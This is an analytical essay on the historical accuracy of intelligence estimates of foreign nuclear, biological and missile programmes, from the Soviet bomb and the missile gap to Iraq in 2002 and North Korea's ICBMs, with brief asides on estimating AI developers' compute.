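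Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* looks more closely at individual estimates, comparing American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The paper includes only assessments that fully analysed how close the country was to nuclear weapons, represented the view of a whole agency or government, and went to senior decision-makers. Bollfrass compared each one with later histories and described where it was accurate, too high or too low, without calculating a score.

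India and Argentina looked alike in many ways. Both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had regional rivals, and were interested in "peaceful" nuclear explosions, supposedly for uses such as engineering. India eventually built an arsenal, but Argentina didn't and probably never intended to.

Only a minority of these assessments were clearly too high, which suggests that agencies did not habitually inflate threats. Most of the clear overestimates were about India, where analysts expected an arms race. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, the American agencies judged it more likely than not that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970, but it had no such arsenal for another two decades. Argentina's rivalry with Brazil did not lead to a similar pattern of overestimates.

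Analysts also made mistakes because they expected an arms race. In December 1973 the British thought India was unlikely to decide on weapons unless China or Pakistan became more threatening. They added, however, that India might develop peaceful nuclear explosives, and five months later it tested one. Analysts had focused so much on India's rivals that they gave too little weight to its other reasons for wanting a nuclear device.

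A country's attitude to the treaties and inspections meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was a useful clue to its intentions. India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped analysts see that it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Argentina's refusal was harder to interpret because its government objected to outside control in general. Analysts also trusted some promises too much. Most assumed that India would not make explosives with foreign technology it had accepted for peaceful use, but it did, using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. British intelligence had considered that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but removed this point before sharing its assessment with allies.

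More information helped analysts describe a country's nuclear capabilities, but did not reliably help them judge its intentions. West Germany collected far less intelligence than the United States, but it exported nuclear technology to Argentina and understood the facilities there well. India was an open democracy that hardly hid its facilities, yet all three countries struggled to predict what it would do. Before India's 1974 test, the Americans had received a few reports that pointed to its intentions. A later review found that analysts had given these reports little attention and that collectors had not followed them up properly.

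An agency could also miss an important facility and still be right about a country's intentions. In 1979 and 1980, British intelligence saw no evidence that Argentina was working on weapons. This was a fair judgement, but the agency didn't know that Argentina was building a secret enrichment plant. American intelligence apparently missed the plant too. The CIA said in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981, but none of its earlier assessments mentioned it.

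This evidence comes from one researcher's reading of two countries' estimates, and that reading is not always consistent. Bollfrass calls the short American assessments of Argentina in the 1970s accurate, but later says the Americans systematically overestimated Argentina in the same decade. Cautious writing also makes accuracy harder to compare. West German intelligence reported facts about India with so little analysis that it had few chances to be wrong.

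### What the scores leave out

CIA analysts tried to measure the accuracy of their estimates and gave up. Between 1955 and 1962, American agencies checked more than 200 estimates against later events, according to *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio, 2016). They found most of the main judgements sound, but used no percentages and apparently no standard method. Abbot Smith, who helped lead the work, later explained in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that a statistical score would be unsatisfactory because some predictions depended on something else happening first, and others were so easy that getting them right proved nothing. In another attempt during the 1970s, half of the predicted events were never resolved either way.

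Miller left out judgements that were too vague to score, which makes the record look better than it was for the people who had to use the estimates. If those judgements count as failures to answer the question, the share of correct answers falls from 78% to 62%. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) draws on nearly 400 declassified estimates and argues that analysts should concentrate on describing their uncertainty accurately, since they often cannot reduce it.

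Researchers can also score only the assessments that governments release. In February 2026 the CIA released a fuller version of the 1963 estimate but still withheld some passages, including some in the section on Israel. West Germany's 1972 study of India's nuclear programme remains secret. Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the withheld material would make the record look better or worse.

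Finally, a forecast can change what happens. A 1961 American review of estimates about India noted that some predictions may have been good when made but failed because the United States then changed its policy, perhaps in response to the estimate itself. The same may have happened with nuclear weapons. In 1965 the presidential Committee on Nuclear Proliferation argued that a major American effort was a promising way to halt or slow their spread, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed three years later. If the effort worked, it made some earlier warnings look like false alarms. Kennedy's forecast is especially hard to score because it assumed there would be no test ban, but several governments signed a partial one in August 1963.

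### Overconfidence among officials

Surveys avoid many of these problems, because a researcher can ask clear questions with known answers. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all studying at four colleges for security professionals. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements about international affairs, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Together they made 63,130 estimates.

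The officials were badly overconfident. Statements that they thought 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and when they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Officials who answered in words instead of numbers did no better. Of the statements they called "almost certain", 32% were false.

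They also leaned towards false alarms. In one experiment, Friedman asked half the officials how likely a statement was to be true, such as that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and asked the other half about the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%, so officials tended to overestimate the probability of whichever version they saw. Asking only "is this country building a bomb?" may therefore push the answer towards yes. Friedman recommends weighing several explanations at once. He gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002, which American analysts thought were for centrifuges but were actually for rockets.

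The survey answers were quick judgments by individuals, while formal estimates are checked much more thoroughly. Overconfidence is also not universal. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the forecasts underconfident, and the American nuclear estimates of the 1960s were much better calibrated than the survey answers. The survey is more relevant to people who judge a rival's progress quickly and never find out whether they were right.

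A warning about overconfidence helped a little. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' mistakes had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. They did better mainly by claiming less certainty, but on average they still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

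## Weapons programmes that were underestimated

American agencies have misjudged several large weapons programmes, in most cases despite already having evidence that supported the correct conclusion. Five of these cases show how analysts came to discount that evidence or look for the wrong thing.

### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

In October 1946 the CIA's analysts expected the Soviet Union to have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), further study made their estimates more precise but less accurate. In December 1947 they doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated it on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their first bomb. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) points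 out that the analysts gave the mid-1953 date again three days before President Truman announced the test.

The CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was almost four years too late. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, also gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was even "remotely possible", and the Soviets beat that date too. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, used the mid-1950 date to argue that the agency had been only a few months out.

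The analysts could see little of the Soviet programme itself, so they reasoned from what it would need. Uranium seemed the easiest requirement to measure. The United States and Britain controlled most of the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2%. Geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviets had small reserves. By 1946 they were mining usable deposits in the Urals, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of these.

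Western intelligence had indirect evidence of the Soviet atomic bomb programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers later showed three rail wagons of calcium leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow.

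The analysts worked out that so much calcium implied two large plutonium reactors, but rejected the idea because by their figures the Soviets did not have the uranium to run them. In the same report, from June 1947, they assumed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

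US analysts also focused on heavy-water reactors, while the Soviets were using graphite. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs one of these materials, in very pure form if it is graphite, to slow its neutrons. In comments on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department reported definite proof that the Soviets had begun a large programme to make heavy water. If they used only heavy water, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The department had heard "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. But it did not rule graphite out, and the estimate kept mid-1950 as the earliest date, partly because the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

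The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Igor Kurchatov, who led the programme, had told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) concluded that a production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. By that estimate, the reactor had been running for about nine months when the State Department reported hearing no rumours.

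American officials also doubted that Soviet industry could build a bomb soon. General Leslie Groves, who had run America's wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how executives whose companies had built the American plants encouraged this view in 1945. The president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one, even with the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a plant to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. The executives knew how hard the work had been and assumed that the Soviets would have to do it the same way.

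The Soviets had a great deal of help in building their first bomb. They knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started, and the American government had published a general account of its methods in August 1945. Two spies inside the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, had each passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied, though they could probably have built a bomb within a few more years without the spies. The CIA's analysts assumed until at least 1950 that espionage against the project had not helped the Soviets. The analysts did know that German scientists were working on uranium in the Soviet Union, but thought the shortage of good ore cancelled out this advantage.

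#### Was the problem poor organisation?

The historian Vince Houghton blames the failure on how the United States organised its intelligence. During the war, Groves controlled all intelligence about the German bomb programme, and his teams correctly found that Germany was far behind. The government broke up that system after the war, and several agencies divided the work on the Soviet Union. Houghton concludes that scientific intelligence works better under a central authority.

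The reviewers in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) were not persuaded. Timothy McDonnell argues that access made the difference, because the Americans became confident about Germany only after their armies had captured its laboratories and scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Nancy Gallagher thinks officials controlled ideas too tightly. Several scientists and diplomats had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949, but officials who wanted to rely on the American monopoly kept such people out of the debate. Joshua Rovner also blames the exclusion of outside scientists, and adds that Groves had played down signs that Germany had no serious programme.

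The information about calcium from Bitterfeld supports the critics. It reached the analysts, who compared it with the uranium figures in a single report and believed the figures. A central office could easily have made the same mistake. Poor access doesn't fully explain the mistake either, because here the analysts had a well-placed source and documents to back him up. Houghton's argument that the subject was neglected is stronger. Steury found that the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them on atomic energy.

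Some useful evidence was public. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a later study in which two RAND Corporation researchers used mostly Russian scientific journals to show that Soviet atomic work had begun during the war. Many American officials had believed it started only afterwards.

### China's uranium bomb, 1964

American agencies knew that China wanted a bomb, and in July 1963 they correctly predicted the approximate date of its first test. But they assumed the bomb would use plutonium, which later led them to a less accurate prediction.

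Washington expected China to begin by testing a plutonium device, as earlier nuclear powers had (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). In 1963 aerial photographs showed what looked like a small plutonium reactor at Baotou. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) bases a timetable on this reactor. If it had started in early 1962, the fuel would need a year in the reactor, and cooling the fuel, extracting the plutonium and making a device would take another 9 to 12 months. China could therefore test a bomb in early 1964, or in late 1964 or 1965 if it had the usual difficulties.

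The analysts also knew about a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou. They thought its main building had at most half the floor area needed to make weapon-grade uranium, and the latest photographs showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. They concluded that Lanzhou could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and probably would not until 1968 or 1969. The CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) had given 1965 as the earliest date, so this estimate also became less accurate as evidence accumulated.

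The Lanzhou enrichment plant began producing 90% enriched uranium on 14 January 1964. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) uses Chinese sources to explain how. The Soviet Union had supplied equipment for the plant before withdrawing its experts in August 1960. The plant was much further along than China's first plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, so China suspended work on the reactor and put the plant first. Workers made the first uranium core for a bomb in May 1964. The reactor did not start until October 1966. Zhang's list of China's plutonium production sites does not include Baotou.

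By August 1964, satellite photographs showed that a test site at Lop Nur, with a 325-foot tower, could be ready in about two months. CIA analysts now believed that the Baotou reactor had started no earlier than late 1963 and that China therefore could not test a plutonium device before mid-1965. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) calls it "incongruous" to prepare a test site so far ahead of a device. The analysts explained this by noting that other Chinese weapons projects had also progressed unevenly. On balance, they did not expect a test before the end of the year.

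In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test a bomb at almost any time. The CIA's analysts still thought the evidence pointed to a test after 1964, unless China had a reactor they had not found. Other officials took the possibility of an earlier test more seriously, and on 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that a test might come soon.

On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, the CIA dropped its August judgement. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964) warned that a test could happen at any time, because the site was ready and Baotou might have started earlier than the agency had thought. But the CIA still maintained that Lanzhou was unfinished and could not supply the material.

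The US Air Force then collected technical evidence that the device had used uranium. This startled the analysts, and in early November the State Department's intelligence staff still could not explain where the uranium had come from. By 24 November the Defense Intelligence Agency had traced it to Lanzhou.

The analysts' mistake about the material mattered more than their error of a few months in the date. In 1963 they expected Baotou to supply one or two crude bombs a year. Zhang cites a 1971 estimate that Lanzhou might have made about 136 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year when it started. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, that is enough for almost five bombs a year.

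### Iraq before 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments knew Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, and many estimates put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away. Analysts focused mostly on gas centrifuges, because Iraq was buying parts for them abroad. IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel and had found none missing.

Iraq's biggest effort used a different method, electromagnetic separation. Machines called calutrons send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way but abandoned the method soon after the war because gaseous diffusion was cheaper. Western analysts thought calutrons were obsolete and did not expect anyone to build them. But they suited Iraq, because much of the technical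 information was public and export controls concentrated on newer methods.

When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had listed two nuclear targets. Inspectors eventually found more than 20 sites connected with Iraq's nuclear programme and described 16 of them as main facilities. An Iraqi defector described the programme after the war. In June, international inspectors photographed trucks leaving a site near Fallujah with parts for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. Iraqi guards fired into the air to stop the inspectors. Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium.

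Iraq's calutrons had made only a small amount of low-enriched uranium, and experts disagreed about whether the country needed one more year or several to build a bomb. But after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. The regular inspections had confirmed that the fuel was still there, but they could not reveal what Iraq intended to do with it.

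### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and came into force in 1975. By then the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to run civilian research institutes and drug factories. Many of them secretly developed diseases such as plague and anthrax as weapons.

American agencies did suspect that the Soviets were breaking the treaty, largely because of military laboratories and an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the biologist Matthew Meselson and others mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, so the anthrax had come through the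 air.

Western agencies badly underestimated the size of the programme and the role of the civilian institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of those institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. He said the whole Soviet programme had employed tens of thousands of people.

Making vaccines takes much of the same equipment as making biological weapons, so analysts could not tell from satellite photographs what Biopreparat was doing. Some analysts also found it hard to believe that the Soviets would expand their biological weapons programme. The United States had ended its own in 1969, partly because it thought such weapons had little military value, and this may have misled these analysts.

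### India's tests of 1998

The CIA knew long before 1998 that India could build nuclear weapons, but it failed to predict India's decision to test them that year. In late 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at Pokhran, the desert site of India's 1974 test. The American ambassador showed Indian officials a photograph, and India called off the test. The Indians also learned from the photograph what the satellites could see.

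In 1998 India hid its preparations for nuclear tests by doing much of the work at night and returning vehicles to their usual places before morning. It put scientists in army uniforms and told only a very small group about the plan. The CIA gave no warning before India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May.

The Bharatiya Janata Party, which came to power in March, had promised in its election manifesto to give India nuclear weapons. But its officials told the Americans that they would review India's defence policy first, and analysts tended to treat the promise as campaign talk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the CIA's inquiry, concluded that analysts and policymakers had assumed India would not test. They expected the new government to weigh consequences such as American sanctions much as they would have themselves.

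### How the mistakes happened

Most of these mistakes would have been easier to correct if analysts had given more weight to a particular signal:

| Programme | Signal that could have corrected the estimate | Did it exist beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Calcium shipments to a uranium plant | Yes, more than two years before the test |
| Chinese bomb | A test site nearly ready for use, and proof that Lanzhou was working | The analysts had the first but not the second |
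| Iraqi enrichment | Orders for large magnet parts, or an insider's account | Iraq had placed such orders abroad, but the defector came forward only after the war |
| Soviet biological weapons | An insider's account of the civilian institutes | Not until 1989, though the Sverdlovsk outbreak was a partial clue |
| Indian tests | The ruling party's promise, and photographs of the site | The promise was public, but India had hidden most of the activity at the site |

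**Watching one technical route** tends to make an estimate too late. If a state can get a bomb by several routes, then

earliest date = the earliest of the dates for each route

The earliest possible date for a weapon depends on the fastest route to it, so leaving out a route can make an estimate of that date too late but never too early. In the Soviet case, the heavy-water route gave a date of mid-1951, while the graphite route gave August 1949. In China's case, analysts tried to correct their timetable by looking for another reactor when they should have reconsidered the enrichment plant. An outsider who judges an AI developer only by its chips could make the same mistake if the developer improves its algorithmic efficiency.

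Analysts are tempted to judge a rival's weapons programme by their own country's past difficulties, because their own programme is often the only one for which they have complete records. In 1947 the CIA assumed that, at worst, a rival would move as fast as the United States had, although a country that follows another can avoid its failed experiments. The same habit can mislead analysts about which methods a rival will choose. The Americans had good reasons to abandon calutrons, but those reasons mattered much less to a country that had trouble buying anything better.

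**Reading no evidence as evidence of absence** is reasonable only when a search would probably have found something. In August 1964 the CIA had photographed about half the places in China where geography would allow a reactor, and had found no other one operating. Suppose that an analyst had begun with a 30% chance that a hidden reactor existed. If b is that starting chance and c is the chance that the search would have found it, then

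chance after an empty search = b × (1 − c) / (b × (1 − c) + 1 − b)

If c is 50%, finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden reactor only from 30% to 18%. If the search had been 90% likely to find a reactor, the chance would have fallen to 4%. There turned out to be no hidden reactor, so the search misled nobody. The lack of rumours about Soviet graphite was much weaker evidence. By March 1948, as Steury notes, CIA officers in the field were reporting that they could learn nothing useful about Soviet science, so c for such rumours was close to zero.

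**Discounting outside help** made the other errors worse. Analysts knew that the Soviet Union had German scientists and that China had Soviet equipment, but they assumed that a shortage of ore would hold back the Soviet programme and that the departure of Soviet experts would hold back the Chinese one. Iraq also bought centrifuge designs and advice from German engineers. Such help is hard to allow for because a stolen design or a few skilled advisers can save years of work without producing anything visible in satellite images.

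Analysts could avoid many misses by always allowing for an undetected route to a weapon or secret help, but their estimates would then be of little use. The CIA did allow for this in 1963, when it warned that China might have an undiscovered reactor and so could test a bomb "at any time". The warning was prudent, but policymakers could not tell from it whether a test would come in 1963 or 1964. If they had acted on every such warning, they would have responded to many programmes that did not exist.

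## Weapons programmes that were overestimated

Governments have also prepared for weapons that did not exist, or that took much longer to build than analysts expected. In the four cases below, analysts had good reasons for suspicion but little direct evidence of how far the programme had progressed.

### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. By mid-1940 Germany controlled a large stock of Belgian uranium ore and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, and it still had some of the world's best physicists. In May 1942 James Conant, who helped direct the American bomb work, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

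By then the German army had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and had passed the research to a civilian council. The physicists carried on at a small scale, mostly trying to build a reactor. The Allies did not know this. Commandos sabotaged the Norwegian plant in February 1943, American aircraft bombed it that November, and the planners of the 1944 Normandy landings kept radiation detectors ready in case the Germans spread radioactive poisons.

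British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany was doing only small-scale nuclear research. General Groves wanted firmer proof, and a mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe to find it. In November 1944 its scientists read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg, and learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The following April, in a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany, the mission found a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

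The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1942, when Germany had the means to try to build one. It was harder to justify by 1944. The American project employed more than 100,000 people and needed enormous factories, and a German project on that scale would probably have left signs that the British could find.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile able to reach the United States. Two months later a version of the same rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The official estimates changed a great deal in three years:

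| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in service |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in service |

In a June 1961 dissent, US Air Force intelligence put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at about 120. The Soviet Union had four in service, at Plesetsk in the north, besides those at its test range. Its first ICBM was huge, took hours to fuel and needed a giant concrete pad beside a railway, so the Soviets built very few and waited for better designs.

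American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956, but the flights ended when the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. That August an American satellite called Corona returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 satellites had photographed most of the areas where analysts expected to see launchers. Launchers of that size would have been hard to miss, so finding none was strong evidence that there were none in those areas. Oleg Penkovsky, a spy in Soviet military intelligence, had also reported that the ICBM programme was behind schedule.

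The agencies had overestimated only one kind of missile. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that the agencies had greatly underestimated the medium-range missiles the Soviets aimed at Europe. By 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out in total numbers. The Americans had assumed that Soviet planners cared most about the United States.

### Iraq in 2002

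In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Most of them believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme in about December 1998, when United Nations inspectors left. They thought, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009 unless it obtained fissile material abroad.

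The agencies' main evidence for an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme was that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most of them thought were for centrifuge rotors. All the agencies agreed that a plant with about 25,000 centrifuges using tubes of that size could make enough uranium for roughly two weapons a year, but Iraq had no such plant.

Two departments dissented. The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge specialists, agreed that Iraq had restarted its programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had an integrated nuclear programme, and refused to predict when it would have a bomb. The bureau thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes, had tested them in ways that did not suggest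 centrifuges, and had made little effort to keep the purchases secret.

After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq's enrichment work had essentially ended in 1991 and that its ability to restart that work had declined since then. It found that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were meant for 81-mm rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from a later presidential inquiry, adds that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts had known this but concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts took this for a cover story.

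The public read a more confident version of the US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes than officials did. The classified version began its main finding with "We judge that". The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left those words out and presented the judgement as fact.

### Long-range missiles in Iran and North Korea

In 1995 American intelligence agencies judged that no new country would have a missile able to reach the contiguous United States within 15 years. Critics in Congress thought this was complacent. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could have such a missile within about five years of deciding to build one. A month later North Korea launched a rocket over Japan, and the agencies had not expected it to have a third stage.

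In their next major estimate, in 1999, the analysts were much more pessimistic. They forecast that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea and probably one from Iran. They also gave more weight to what countries could do, as opposed to what they were likely to do, and counted a missile as a threat from its first successful flight test, before any deployment.

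In 2010 the Defense Department thought Iran could test an ICBM by 2015 with enough foreign help, but Iran had not tested one by then. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said Iran could have a militarily useful ICBM by 2035 if it decided to build one. Iranian officials have said that they limit their missiles to a range of about 2,000 km, so Iran may not have been trying to build an ICBM.

North Korea first flew an ICBM in July 2017, later than the 1999 estimate implied but sooner than officials then expected. Good Authority cites a newspaper report that the incoming Trump administration had been led to expect it would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a nuclear missile able to hit an American city. That same July, the Defense Intelligence Agency changed its estimate of when North Korea would have a reliable nuclear-armed ICBM from 2020 to 2018. North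 Korea had begun testing much more often, with an engine that some analysts traced to a Soviet design. In the Good Authority article, Bollfrass notes that American agencies had warned for decades that North Korea would be able to reach the mainland at about this time. The agencies forecast the decade better than they tracked the last two years of the programme.

### From what a country could do to what it would do

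All four estimates depended on capacity. Analysts can often work out roughly how much a country's factories, ore or scientists would allow it to produce. But

output = capacity × share of capacity used

and the share depends on decisions that outsiders rarely see. The 1958 missile figures described what Soviet industry was able to build, and the Soviets chose to use only a tiny part of that ability. The calculation about 25,000 centrifuges was also about capacity, in this case of a plant that nobody had built. People who estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips its developer owns can make the same mistake.

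Worst-case planning can turn an unlikely possibility into a forecast. Suppose that being unprepared for a real weapon costs M, and preparing for one that does not exist costs A. It is then worth preparing if the probability of the weapon is greater than

A / (A + M)

If M is 20 times A, the government should prepare at any probability above about 5%. The Allies had a good case for bombing the Norwegian plant even if a German bomb was unlikely. But if analysts build the same allowance into their estimate, policymakers who add their own margin will count it twice. Such margins also compound quickly. If an analyst picks a pessimistic value at each of three independent steps, and each value has a 10% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all three is one in a thousand.

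A target may also want outsiders to overestimate it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Wohlstetter thinks he deliberately made the world believe in a larger force than he had. According to *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010), Saddam Hussein wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he might have forbidden weapons, but he also wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, which required convincing it that he had none. Jervis, a political scientist who studied the intelligence failure for the American government, finds the policy hard to understand even in retrospect.

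Analysts who expect deception can easily treat every denial as confirmation. Suppose an innocent Iraq would certainly have said the tubes were for rockets, and a guilty Iraq would have said so 90% of the time. The explanation should then have made analysts slightly less suspicious. It would have justified more suspicion only if guilty governments were more likely than innocent ones to offer such explanations.

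### Overcorrection

Agencies that have just missed a programme tend to overestimate the next one. The size of Iraq's hidden programme surprised American agencies in 1991, and the WMD Commission found that this influenced their assessments for years. In 1997 the agencies still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme. They thought it would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material, but could not say whether that period had already begun. Some analysts later required evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, which no inspection could fully provide.

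Overcorrection can also make estimates too low. Wohlstetter argued that the panic over missiles after Sputnik was a reaction to having underestimated how soon the Soviets could test an ICBM, and that embarrassment over the missile gap then pushed forecasts down. To test this, he collected 51 long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from American defence secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1971, each with a high and a low figure. The low figure never exceeded the number the Soviets actually deployed, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times.

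On average, the middle of the forecast range was 67% of the true number for ICBMs and 74% for submarine missiles. Those percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles were already in place or under construction when the predictions were made. Excluding those missiles, the Soviets added about three times as many ICBMs as forecast. In January 1968 the defence secretary reported that Soviet ICBM launchers had grown from 340 to 720 in a year, but he still predicted a slowdown.

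Wohlstetter blames both the swing after the missile gap and a belief about Soviet aims. Many American strategists thought a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, because that many could destroy a country's main cities, and they assumed the Soviets agreed.

This is strong evidence against the view Wohlstetter was disputing, that the United States always exaggerated the Soviet threat. But the 51 predictions, like Miller's 199 judgements, are not fully independent. The "true" numbers were also official American estimates, made after the missiles were in place.

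### Pressure from the people who read the estimates

Intelligence agencies work for governments that often have strong views about their rivals. In *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, a job-market paper from the University of Cambridge, Latham looked for the effect of those views on estimates of the Soviet arsenal. The paper begins with a model of an intelligence chief who wants to keep the job. A president who already believes the threat is large will tend to see an alarming report as a sign that the chief is competent. A chief with imperfect information therefore has a reason to slant reports towards the president's beliefs, especially if nobody is likely to check the reports.

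To test this, Latham took about 300 figures from top-secret reports on Soviet ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers. Some were estimates of the current force and others were forecasts. The error in each is the reported number minus the number that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published after the Cold War. Latham measured how hawkish each president was in two ways:

- a standard score of political ideology, based on the positions the president took on votes in Congress
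- the words in the president's earlier speeches on defence, compared with those of the most liberal and most conservative tenths of Congress

The second measure uses only speeches from before the president could see secret intelligence, so the reports cannot have influenced it.

More hawkish presidents received higher estimates, by about 60 weapons of each type for each standard deviation of hawkishness. The effect was larger in forecasts than in estimates of current forces, as one would expect if analysts slant the figures that are hardest to check. It was not statistically significant in a president's first year, perhaps because analysts needed time to learn what the president believed.

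The main weakness is that the 300 figures cover only seven presidents. Eisenhower's presidency, which included most of the missile gap, had by far the largest average overestimate, but he ranks as fairly dovish on the measure based on speeches. When Latham used percentage errors instead of numbers of weapons, the result for that measure stayed significant only if Latham left Eisenhower out. Hawkish presidents also tended to win elections when relations with the Soviet Union were tense, and tension could have made analysts more pessimistic too. The main results hold after adjusting for this tension, but those with percentage errors do not.

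Latham and Wohlstetter also explain some of the same errors differently. Both find that American estimates were too low under President Johnson. Under Latham's model, the cause would be a dovish president, while Wohlstetter attributes the low estimates largely to the reaction against the missile gap. Seven presidents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

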